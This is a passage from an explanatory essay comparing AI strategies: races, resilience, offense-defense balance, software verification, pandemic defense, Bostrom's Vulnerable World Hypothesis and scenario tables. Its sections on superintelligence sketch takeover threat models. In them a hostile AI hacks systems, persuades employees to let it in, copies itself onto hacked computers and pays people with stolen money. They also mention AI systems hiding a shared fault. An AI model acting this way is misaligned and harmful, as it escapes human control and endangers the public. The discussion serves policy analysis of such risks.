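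All four models leave out attack, which is a bigger problem for analyzing a follower's choices than a leader's. In the models, a side that is losing can race harder, take fewer precautions or hold back, but it can't steal the leader's model, sabotage its data centers or start a war. Easy attack would probably raise W, since a winner could do more with its victory, and a higher W would make racing more attractive. But easy attack would also give the follower a way to stop the leader without racing, which can't be represented by changing W.

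The models also assume that both sides know roughly how large the lead is. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is stronger. Suppose two evenly matched countries each believe they are ahead by 0.1. In Roussel and colleagues' equations, with σ = 0.1 and W = 1, a mutual pause then becomes possible at C = 0.4 instead of C = 1.6, because each country thinks it would probably win anyway. Outside the model, the same mistake could lead to war, because each would expect to win.

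The number of competitors also matters, and three of the four models have only two competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer on one side of that market size and more dangerous on the other. The paper finds that mergers or limits on resources can help in some conditions.

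## When can widespread defenses replace control of AI development?

Decisive interventions, protected leads, sabotage and treaties all aim to control who builds the most powerful AI or how quickly. Supporters of resilience expect such control to fail or to have too many downsides. They would rather prepare for a world in which many people have powerful AI, by fixing the software that attackers would break into and getting ready for the diseases they might release.

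This makes sense if capabilities spread quickly and no lead lasts. If a government could keep dangerous AI away from terrorists for 50 years, it would have much less need to protect every hospital against them. But defenders also need time to prepare, and they have to be able to win once they have prepared. For each dangerous capability,

time to build and install the defense < time until attackers have the capability

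If a hospital needs 18 months to secure its computers and criminals will have a powerful hacking model in 8 months, the hospital will be exposed for 10 months. So when capabilities spread faster, a country needs resilience more but has less time to build it.

### Why not keep dangerous AI in a few hands?

Policies that limit who can get powerful AI are a form of nonproliferation, a term borrowed from nuclear weapons policy. The policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the nuclear comparison fails because an AI capability gets much cheaper after someone first achieves it. She imagines a world where a nuclear bomb takes less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

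At the rate of improvement Scher and colleagues cite, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1 million in a little over four years. Toner still thinks export controls are useful for limiting who can build the very largest computing clusters, but they can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, add that developers can't make a model refuse every harmful request, because the harm often depends on things the model can't see. A model asked to write a persuasive email, for example, may not know whether it is for marketing or a scam. People mostly stop email scams with spam filters, safer browsers and staff training, and Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defenses against AI misuse to sit outside the model too. A country that relies on keeping models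 secret may have no other defense if one leaks.

A later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), points to the early internet, when worms did billions of dollars of damage and 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites. People responded by paying for reports of bugs, improving browsers and installing fixes faster, without restricting access to computers. Automated tools that found bugs far better than unaided people could were free to download, and came to be used mainly for defense. This is encouraging, but people could learn from those attacks because they survived them, and they might not survive an engineered pandemic.

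### How much control would remain?

Few supporters of resilience want to give up control entirely. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), an early academic case for the strategy, calls adaptation a complement to measures that change what AI can do. The versions of the strategy below differ in how much control they keep and in their plans for very rapid AI progress.

| | Main goal | Control over AI | If AI improves very quickly |
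|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin | Make defense easier without concentrating power | Legal liability and, if necessary, a temporary pause | Use the pause to build defenses |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Limit the damage from accidents and misuse as AI spreads | As few limits as possible on who has AI | Be ready to change course |
| Toner | Prepare for particular kinds of misuse before they become common | Short delays before capabilities spread | Preparation may not be enough |

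In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues for defensive acceleration as a way to protect people without giving central authorities more power. He thinks that when attacking is easy, the danger is political as well as physical, because frightened people may accept a protector who then never gives up power. He adds that authorities can also be the source of the danger, citing government-funded virus research that may have started the COVID-19 pandemic and the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that the virus spreads through the air.

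The criticism he found most convincing came from people who expected superintelligence within about six years, too soon for good defenses to be ready. In reply, he first suggested legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to do serious harm, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

If that weren't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware could contain a chip that shuts it down unless three international bodies all sign an approval every week. Manufacturers would have to install the chips well before the emergency. The approval would cover every device or none, so no government could exempt its own military. Buterin considers this a stopgap, since within five years a laptop will probably be able to do what now takes a supercomputer. Still,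 his version of resilience includes a form of coordinated slowdown.

Narayanan and Kapoor see less need for an emergency brake on AI development. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change the economy gradually, as companies build products, reorganize work and deal with regulators. But they acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for any of this. Slow adoption might therefore protect workers from sudden unemployment but leave hospitals without AI defenses when criminals already have AI weapons. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument is much stronger for threats from criminals and terrorists than for a country that fears a rival's superintelligence.

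### How long do defenders have?

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can use the newest AI to prepare, and they can also train hospital staff, stockpile masks and plan how to recover from an attack.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can delay the spread of a capability, for example by keeping new models private for a while, and researchers can forecast it earlier. She thought the buffer for helping novices make known pathogens had already begun when OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so.

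The buffer between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its spread is now short. In a 2026 article for Noahpinion, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese and open-weight models were about eight months behind the frontier. They expected Chinese organizations to have a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of the year, which left the United States about four months to prepare. Criminals don't have to wait for training to become cheap if someone else trains a similar model and publishes it.

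A fast takeoff could make the buffer even shorter. If the leader and its followers all progressed ten times as fast, an eight-month buffer would shrink to about 24 days. If only the leader sped up, defenders would still have eight months but might have to prepare for several years' worth of new capabilities at once. Toner says she wouldn't like humanity's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic disruption and a possible loss of control over AI.

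### Does more effort favor attackers or defenders?

Even with enough time, defenders might lose if AI helps attackers more. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) finds that when both sides put more effort into a conflict, this often helps attackers at first and defenders later.

One of their examples is a wall along a border. If the wall covers half the border, an attacker can go around it. A wall twice as long costs about twice as much but is far more than twice as useful, because it leaves no gap. France's fortifications on its eastern border, the Maginot Line, didn't extend along the border with Belgium, and Germany invaded through Belgium in 1940.

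Their model of software works in a similar way. A program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, both at random, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

A × (N − D) / N

Suppose a program has ten flaws and both sides always find the same number:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
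|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

Suppose a system has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender both search for them. When each finds only a few, they mostly find different ones, so better tools on both sides help the attacker. Once each finds more than half the flaws, further improvement helps the defender. A defender that finds all ten is safe however hard the attacker looks.

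The result changes if both sides use similar AI and tend to find the same flaws. If they found the same five, the attacker could use none of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider the short-term effect of automated bug-finding uncertain. In the long run, they think it would clearly favor defenders if defenders could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers added new ones.

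Giving defenders better tools first can also move them past the dangerous middle of the table. Fist and Khan report that AI's hacking ability doubles about every five months, so a model eight months ahead would be about three times as capable. Suppose it therefore finds three times as many flaws. If an attacker with an older model finds three and a defender with the newest model finds nine, the attacker can use only 0.3 flaws on average, compared with 2.1 if both find three. A resilience strategy can therefore work without a lasting lead, but a temporary lead helps if the leader shares its tools with defenders.

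More effort favors defenders in the end only if a fully defended point can withstand attack and defenders can cover every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship defending itself against missiles can meet the second condition. If each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of stopping one missile, ten interceptors let through an average of one missile out of ten, but 1,000 interceptors let through 100 out of 1,000. The ship can't build a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn.

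### Why software is a hopeful case

Software comes close to meeting both conditions. A program has a limited number of flaws, a good fix removes a flaw completely, and developers can copy the fix to millions of computers at almost no cost. They can also remove many flaws at once by rewriting old code in a safer programming language. If the rewrite removed six of the ten flaws in the example, a defender would need to find only the remaining four.

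Developers can sometimes go further and prove mathematically that a program has a certain property. This is called formal verification, and it used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years.

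People don't have to trust the AI that writes such a proof. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small program checks every step and rejects an invalid proof, and the AI can then try again. Developers have verified the checker itself, so it is almost impossible for a false proof to pass.

But a proof covers only the property and conditions it specifies. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), these proofs rule out crashes and memory errors at 239 points where the libraries receive data. They apply to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes on a simplified model of one kind of computer. A program that never crashes might still give a stranger access to medical records, and a proof about software doesn't stop someone from tricking an employee into revealing a password.

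Defenders also have to install the fixes. The formula treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, but if a hospital has installed only seven of ten fixes, an attacker that knows all ten flaws still has three ways in. Publishing a fix can also help the attacker by showing where the flaw is.

So it matters who gets the best tools and who has the staff to use them. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers under Project Glasswing, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. OpenAI has a similar program called Daybreak. Narayanan and Kapoor consider efforts like Glasswing important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals, power companies and small government agencies often can't defend themselves without help. They blame the neglect of these institutions partly on politics, since a president can quickly restrict a few AI companies, but securing thousands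 of institutions takes laws, money and cooperation among many agencies.

Better defenses can reduce the need for restrictions. Fist and Khan argue that the US government might not have responded to the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable by restricting its use if software had been much more secure at the start of 2026 and experts had been able to fix new flaws quickly.

### Why biology is harder

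The human immune system can't be updated remotely the way software can. Fist and Khan argue that biological attackers mostly lack knowledge, including practical laboratory skills, while defenders mostly lack factories, equipment and buildings with clean air. They expect AI to help attackers more because it can provide knowledge much faster than it can build factories. They also say that experts still disagree about how much AI helps novices make biological weapons. As of mid-2025, studies hadn't found a significant effect, but models have become better at biology since then.

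Attackers also need physical materials and equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop them when they try to get these, for example by checking orders for synthetic DNA. This could prevent an attack without restricting AI, but it works less well if an attacker can find a supplier that doesn't check.

After a pathogen starts to spread, defense depends on what the public does. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which buildings already have good air filters, people carry devices that detect the virus, and instructions for making a vaccine are available within weeks. In this scenario, about 60 percent of people wear a mask when their device detects the virus and stay home if they test positive, and the disease disappears in two months.

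An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other person on average. Suppose that number is three without any defenses, air filters cut it in half, and people who follow the advice neither catch nor spread the virus. If 60 percent follow it, the number falls to 0.6 (3 × 0.5 × 0.4). The outbreak would grow if there were no filters (1.2), or if there were filters but only 25 percent of people followed the advice (about 1.1).

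This makes biology easier to defend than software in one respect, because defenders don't have to protect everyone. But an attacker could choose a more contagious virus. If each case would otherwise infect nine people, more than 78 percent of the population would have to follow the advice even with the filters. Governments can't count on that much cooperation, and Buterin thinks compulsory social distancing and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic caused a political backlash that may last for decades.

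Defenses that work against many diseases, such as air filters, masks and broad antiviral drugs, have a big advantage because governments can prepare them before they know which pathogen to expect and before an adaptation buffer begins. If factories and stockpiles take several years to build, governments may need to start before AI can help anyone make a weapon.

### Would these defenses stop a superintelligence?

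Defenses that are good enough against criminals may fail against an AI much smarter than the people who built the defenses. Toner says her argument doesn't cover AI takeover. People have long experience with criminals getting new tools but no experience with machines more capable than themselves, so she is much less confident that they could adapt.

Buterin thinks many of the same defenses would help against an AI takeover, because the AI would probably hack computers, release a plague or manipulate people. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that secure infrastructure would also protect against misaligned AI, though they consider such a catastrophe speculative. They add that developers can examine an AI's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deception.

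Fixing software flaws may not keep out a superintelligence that can detect flaws the defenders' tools miss. If defenders fix all 10 flaws that their best tools can detect, but a superintelligence can detect 20, it still has 10 ways in, and more work with the same tools won't help. A correct proof that the software has a particular security property would hold against an attacker of any intelligence, but only for that property. The superintelligence could still look for a weakness in the hardware or persuade an employee to let it in.

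A common reply is that defenders would have powerful AI too. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) parodies a typical social media argument in which one side warns about AI-made bioweapons and the other answers that good AI will defeat rogue AI. The serious version of this reply is that if many AI systems are about equally capable, the defenders' systems can find the same 20 flaws, and a hostile system has to overcome all the other systems.

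The reply is weaker in a fast takeoff, because even a six-month lead could leave other AI systems no better able than people to stop the best one. The other systems also have to be willing to help. If companies train their systems in similar ways, many could have the same hidden fault and fail together, as computers running Microsoft Windows did when a single worm could infect them all. Even a trustworthy system would need filters, masks and factories to stop a fast-spreading disease.

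Making powerful AI widely available would help keep defenders close to the frontier, but it would also give more people the chance to build something they can't control. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open releases could make a superintelligence harder to contain. They would still cautiously encourage these releases for now, but be prepared to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. A government could then stop further releases, but it couldn't recall models people had already downloaded.

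## Are there conditions under which no acceptable strategy works?

Every strategy needs some favorable condition, such as a long lead, enough time or a defense that works. In the worst case, none of these is available. Whether any strategy then remains depends on what people are willing to accept. One reasonable standard is that a strategy must not:

- give one actor control of the world
- coerce large numbers of people, for example by watching everyone all the time
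- depend on luck, such as alignment turning out to be easy.

By this standard, governments may inspect data centers and shut down an AI company, but they may not put a camera in every home. Someone who thinks the only alternative is extinction might accept more intrusive measures.

### Eliminating the strategies

In the hardest case, leads are short, takeoff is fast and offense dominates. Suppose several AI projects are within a month of one another, takeoff lasts three months, and making superintelligence safe takes a year. Superintelligence can design a weapon that takes ten days to prepare, while a defense against it takes two years. We can use these invented numbers to check each strategy.

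In the model by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, a one-month lead is enough for the leader to disarm its rivals. An attack succeeds if it takes less time than the lead and the defense combined, and here the attack takes ten days and the defense two years, so the leader would win even with no lead. But if the leader waits, a rival can have the same weapon ready 30 days later, so each has a strong reason to strike first. The leader would also have to rely on an AI that it has had at most four months to make safe, and if the attack worked, the leader would control the world. Intervention therefore fails the standard even if it succeeds militarily.

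Burning the lead adds one month to the three months of takeoff, which is far too little for a year of safety work.

Threatening sabotage does not work here because the sabotage would come too late. The government in the earlier example needed 105 days to detect a project, decide and act, about two weeks longer than this takeoff lasts. It could try to act faster, but *Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that people will probably recognize the decisive moment only in hindsight. To be sure of acting in time, a government would have to attack on weak evidence and stop several projects.

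A deal would also take too long, because the equipment to verify it would need a year or two to develop. Governments could agree to stop first and build the equipment later, as in Plan A, but they would have only weeks to negotiate and no good way to catch cheating in the meantime. Widespread defenses fail too, because nobody can build them before the weapon exists.

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) reached a similar conclusion. He doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or resilience would be enough. The remaining options were extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or relying on a friendly AI that people could no longer correct.

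Easy alignment wouldn't solve the whole problem either. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is that superintelligence gives people power and makes dangerous technologies easier to create. If offense dominates, an AI that does exactly what its owner wants could still help the owner kill millions of people.

### What if one condition improves?

Some strategies return when one of the three variables changes and the others stay the same.

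| Change | What returns | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| The lead grows from one month to 12 | Spending the lead on safety | Rivals still arrive a year later |
| Takeoff lengthens from three months to three years | Threats of sabotage and a verified deal | Governments have to start early |
| Defense becomes easier than attack | Resilience | People have to install the defenses in time |

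A leader with a 12-month lead has up to 15 months to do a year of safety work. But its rivals can still build the weapon after they catch up, so the leader has to use that time to negotiate a deal with them. Without a deal, its only option is to disarm them by force, which would again give it control of the world.

A slower takeoff helps more. If it lasts three years, a government that needs 105 days to respond has more than two and a half years to spare. There would also be time for two years of work on verification and, even without a lead, for the year of safety work. The deal would still have to last, because there would still be no defense against the weapon.

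Easier defense protects the rival only if it saves enough time to make up for the leader's head start. If the leader can prepare an attack in less time than its lead, even an instant defense comes too late. For example, if the rival is 30 days behind and an attack takes 25 days to prepare, the leader wins because its attack is ready five days before the rival can start on a defense.

Short leads can help defenders, because many AI systems are then nearly as capable as the best one. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin argues that if the leading AI could industrialize the countryside by 2030, the runner-up could fit people's buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then too. This is a good reply to the assumption that AI will speed up only the attacker's construction. However, *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that defensive AI has to obey the law.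 A hostile AI can copy itself onto hacked computers and hire people with stolen money, while a defensive AI may need permission to enter each building.

### Does every world tend toward dominant offense?

Tyre thinks good defenses would probably not last. The argument in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* has two parts.

First, the attacker can choose to fight in the field where defenders are weakest. Suppose there are ten kinds of attack, and defenders have an independent 90 percent chance of being able to stop each kind. The chance that they can stop all ten is only about 35 percent. An attacker that wins in one field may also gain resources that help it win in others.

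Second, each new generation of technology changes the offense–defense balance. Armored knights dominated battlefields until longbows and firearms made them vulnerable. Tyre expects advanced AI to open up new technologies every few months or faster. If each generation had a 20 percent chance of producing a cheap weapon that nobody could stop, the chance of at least one such weapon appearing within ten generations would be 89 percent.

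One objection is that attackers often lose. A reader pointed out to Tyre that Russia could choose among many ways to attack Ukraine but still failed to defeat it. Tyre replies that Russia wanted to conquer Ukraine, and that it has enough nuclear weapons to destroy the country if that were its aim. This limits Tyre's argument to attackers who don't need to preserve what they attack, which might include terrorists or a hostile AI but excludes most governments.

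The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* makes a broader version of this point: the balance depends on who is attacking, where and for what purpose. An attacker might need three times the defender's resources to seize half of a mountainous country, but only equal resources to seize all of it. But one of the essay's examples supports Tyre. When a country builds walls against one neighbor, another neighbor can more safely attack it with a contagious disease, because the disease is now less likely to spread back across the border.

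Weapons that win on every front are also rare. German submarines threatened Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany still lost. A reader commenting on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* thought biotechnology came closest to favoring the attacker that strongly, and doubted that every other field would too. Tyre's argument requires only one such field, but an attack in that field must be enough to win the whole conflict. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adopts the same condition and suggests using several imperfect layers of defense. An attack that must get past three independent layers, each with an even chance of stopping it, succeeds only one time in eight.

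Cost can also keep a weapon rare, as it has with nuclear weapons. Tyre replies that to ban expensive weapons, governments would have to predict what the next generation of AI could invent and act in time. The strategy would fail if even one invention turned out to be cheap.

Fear of retaliation gives an attacker another reason to hold back. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that an AI is less likely to attack if it doesn't know whether it is ahead, because a rival might strike while the AI is still preparing. Having many rivals also discourages an attack, since the attacker has to defeat all of them. But they expect the leader to attack if failure carries no substantial penalty. Fear of retaliation also does little to stop people who are willing to die.

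Tabarrok offers historical evidence against large shifts in the offense–defense balance. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks haven't overwhelmed the internet. Deaths in war, as a share of the population, show almost no long-term trend between 1400 and 2013. Tabarrok suggests this is because attackers also have to defend themselves, so a technology that helps only attack or only defense doesn't change the balance of power much.

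This evidence is weaker than it looks because death rates are a poor measure of the offense–defense balance. The First World War is famous for favoring defenders, but it was also one of the deadliest wars. Readers of Tabarrok's essay also noted that the rate has swung between about one and 100 deaths per 100,000 people a year. A similar swing with a much deadlier weapon could be fatal even if the balance would later have returned to normal. The historical record also can't include a shift that caused extinction, because no one would have survived to record it.

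The second part of Tyre's argument depends on the risk staying high in every generation. But defenses can accumulate. A good air filter, for example, still works against next year's virus. If the 20 percent risk halved with each generation, the chance of ever getting an unstoppable weapon would be only about 35 percent. Tyre has shown that one lasting period of strong defense isn't enough to make the world safe forever, but not that every world ends up in the hardest regime. That regime also requires short leads and a fast takeoff, which don't follow from the attacker's choice of weapon.

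### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) considers the same danger for technology in general. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (a mixture of good and bad), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

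According to the hypothesis, continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people have many different motives, with a few willing to destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Devastation means that at least 15 percent of the world's population dies, or that the world economy shrinks by more than half for over a decade.

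Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have a reason to do something devastating | A nuclear power can strike first and escape retaliation |
| 2b | Many people benefit from small harms that add up to a disaster | Global warming is several times worse than it really is |
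| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk that causes a disaster by accident | A physics experiment destroys the planet |

The hardest AI regime could combine cheap weapons that would let small groups kill huge numbers of people (type 1) with competition that would push companies and governments to take risks (type 2a). Bostrom's example of the latter is a leading AI developer that has to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to a more reckless competitor.

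If mass destruction becomes easy, persuading most dangerous people to change their minds isn't enough. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 in a world of eight billion, would cause such destruction and couldn't be deterred. He estimates that halving their number would reduce the risk by perhaps only 5 or 10 percent, because a much smaller group might still be enough to cause it.

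A general solution to this type of vulnerability would require extremely effective preventive policing. In Bostrom's most extreme illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI analyzes the recordings as they arrive and alerts an officer if someone seems to be preparing an attack. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover everyone in the world for less than 1 percent of global output.

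Policing individuals doesn't help when governments have reasons to cause harm. Bostrom thinks preventing that harm would require global governance strong enough to make every country cooperate even when its vital interests are at stake. In theory, one superpower could provide this by imposing its rules on everyone else.

The two measures together would stabilize most vulnerabilities, but neither clearly meets the standard for an acceptable strategy. Universal surveillance would coerce almost everyone, and a dominant superpower would control the world. An institution that many countries governed together might be acceptable if those countries could limit its power.

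### Is the protection worth the loss of freedom?

Universal surveillance could help a dictator prevent a rebellion, or help an intolerant majority persecute people with unpopular beliefs. Even without such abuse, people could become afraid to speak freely if they knew someone might be listening. If a harmful ideology took hold in a world government, there might be no other country left to show that a better system was possible.

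Bostrom raises these objections himself and doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh them. He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* says that critics often misread Bostrom. In the commenter's reading, Bostrom considers mass surveillance necessary only for particular inventions, such as a biological weapon that lets one person kill billions.

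Others doubt that the danger is great enough to justify such measures. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. If the share were one in a billion, there would be about eight such people worldwide. The damage would be limited if each could destroy one city, but one person would be enough if a single virus could kill billions. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on Overcoming Bias, says he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more harm. He also worries that planning for unlikely extremes leads to bad policy.

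Governments could build a surveillance system in advance but keep most of it switched off. Bostrom suggests requiring permission from several independent parties and showing officials only the information they need. These safeguards might reduce abuse, but a future government could remove them and use the system already in place. Bostrom replies that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. That is possible, but only if the people who build the first system can keep control of it.

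### Why the useful choices come earlier

Bostrom's strongest argument for acting early is that governments may not have time to prepare once a threat appears. A blogger might explain how to use a new biology paper to make a weapon, leaving governments only hours or days to respond. A surveillance system would take years to build, and international negotiations can take decades.

Governments also have to begin the less drastic measures before a fast takeoff. If verification equipment or a defense takes two years to develop and takeoff lasts three months, they have to begin at least 21 months before takeoff to have it ready by the end, and two years before to have it ready at the start.

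Waiting can also make an acceptable strategy, such as a halt, unacceptable. Once better algorithms let ordinary computers train dangerous AI, inspectors would have to watch everyone, not just data centers, to enforce a halt.

Bostrom recommends starting with limited measures in the fields most likely to produce a black ball. Governments can track dangerous biological materials, check the backgrounds of people who work with them, and have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. They can also pay for air filters and better detection of outbreaks. Bostrom calls the general principle differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. These steps don't require universal surveillance, but they protect against only some of the possible dangerous inventions.

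Support for these preparations is hard to get before a disaster happens. Bostrom expects people to accept drastic measures after losing a few cities, but thinks the political will might never appear without such clear evidence. A fast takeoff could leave no time to prepare between the first disaster and an irrecoverable one, so governments would have to pay for the preparations while many voters still doubted the danger.

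## Which other variables can change the answer?

Even with the same lead, takeoff speed and offense–defense balance, two countries could need different strategies. For example, making superintelligence safe might take one year or thirty, and a rival might be racing or hardly trying. Several published comparisons of AI strategy sort possible futures by variables like these.

### Eight worlds

Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*, ask three questions about the future. (Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser.)

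- Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or will it level off for a long time?
- Will other countries find it easy or hard to copy a breakthrough?
- Is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or does it mainly want to use AI widely and copy American breakthroughs?

Each question has two possible answers, so there are eight possible worlds:

| World | Superintelligence | Copying | China | Main advice to the United States |
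|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Racing | Get there first, and work with China to avoid losing control |
| Two | Yes | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead and let safety set the pace |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Racing | Stay at the frontier and build resilience |
| Four | Yes | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to block others or strengthen defenses |
| Five | No | Hard | Racing | Invest for the long term and adopt AI quickly |
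| Six | No | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and shared prosperity |
| Seven | No | Easy | Racing | Spread American AI abroad before China spreads its own |
| Eight | No | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied AI the global standard |

In World One, whoever builds superintelligence first may keep the advantage for a long time. Sullivan and Feldman think the United States might have to consider a new Manhattan Project, with public money and military-level secrecy. The United States would tighten export controls as far as it could enforce them and protect its models and data centers against theft and sabotage. It would also have a strong reason to talk to China, since either country could lose control of its AI. Sullivan and Feldman consider a deal to limit development plausible but fragile. If the United States built superintelligence first, it would have to decide whether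 to stop everyone else from following.

In World Three, rivals soon copy every breakthrough, so preparing for attacks is more useful than trying to stop other countries from getting AI. Sullivan and Feldman would still keep the United States at the frontier, because even a short period behind China could leave it vulnerable. They see little security value in a single national champion, since others would copy whatever it built. Export controls would be almost useless if China could make its own advanced chips, but they could still delay China if it depended on stolen models or on training its models to imitate American ones.

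World Six is much more comfortable. The United States can use AI to develop medicines, improve education and revive struggling industries, and it has time to make AI safe and accountable. It would share AI with partner countries but keep the most important parts at home. It would care more about the safety of the systems it exports than about how quickly they spread.

The question about superintelligence partly concerns takeoff speed, and the question about copying concerns how long a lead lasts. Whether China is racing is a separate variable. But Sullivan and Feldman don't ask whether attack or defense is easier, and the answer could change their advice. Resilience is a sensible response to World Three if defenders can fix most of the flaws in their software. If anyone with a copied model can make a virus that nobody can stop, resilience isn't enough, and the United States has a much stronger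 reason to seek a deal with China. The offense–defense balance also affects whether the winner in World One could stop others from following.

Sullivan and Feldman expect to revise their questions. If superintelligence turns out to be within reach, they suggest asking whether it will be beneficial or dangerous.

### Three strategies compared by timeline and alignment difficulty

Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024), in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, put the danger of superintelligence at the center of their comparison. They consider three strategies:

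- Cooperative development, in which several regulated developers build defensive technologies before dangerous AI spreads
- Strategic advantage, in which the United States or a group of allies takes over its AI labs, or comes close to it, and tries to win the race
- A global moratorium, in which countries together slow or stop the development of frontier AI

The best strategy depends on how many years remain until AI can fully replace a human remote worker, and on how hard alignment is. Martin and colleagues rate alignment difficulty from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, current training methods are enough. At levels 4 to 7, developers need methods that are still experimental, such as examining a model's internal workings. At levels 8 to 10, alignment either requires fundamentally new approaches or is impossible.

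| Alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if AI is only two or three years away | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

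If alignment is easy and AI is coming soon, the main dangers are misuse and hostile rivals, which a single dominant project might control. If alignment is very hard, nobody can control the result, so it doesn't matter who wins. But with more than 20 years to prepare, ordinary research might solve even very hard alignment problems. Greenblatt's forecast that AI will beat all humans at their jobs by about 2031 or 2032 is close to the five-year boundary. If alignment is easy, a one-year error in that forecast could change the recommendation from strategic advantage to cooperative development.

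Takeoff speed and the offense–defense balance don't appear in the table because Martin and colleagues expect them to correlate with the other two variables, timelines and alignment difficulty. They expect a slower takeoff if AI is further away. They expect offense to be stronger if alignment is hard, because people then can't build reliable defensive AI, and if timelines are short, because there is less time to install defenses.

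These tendencies are plausible but have important exceptions. Martin and colleagues themselves warn that if chips kept improving during a moratorium on research, AI might advance very rapidly once the moratorium ended. Superintelligence would then come late, but takeoff would be fast. An AI that is easy to align could still help terrorists make a weapon that nobody can stop.

A more serious problem is that using the table requires knowing how hard alignment is, and people don't know. Even a modest chance that it is very hard might be a reason to prefer a moratorium, because extinction is so much worse than delay. Roussel and colleagues cite data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom 38 to 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe such as the permanent loss of human control.

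To see how much this matters, suppose there is an 80 percent chance that alignment is easy and a 20 percent chance that it is very hard. The risks in this table are invented:

| Strategy | Risk of catastrophe if alignment is easy | Risk if it is very hard | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic advantage | 5% | 90% | 22% |
| A moratorium that works | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| A moratorium that fails | 40% | 95% | 51% |

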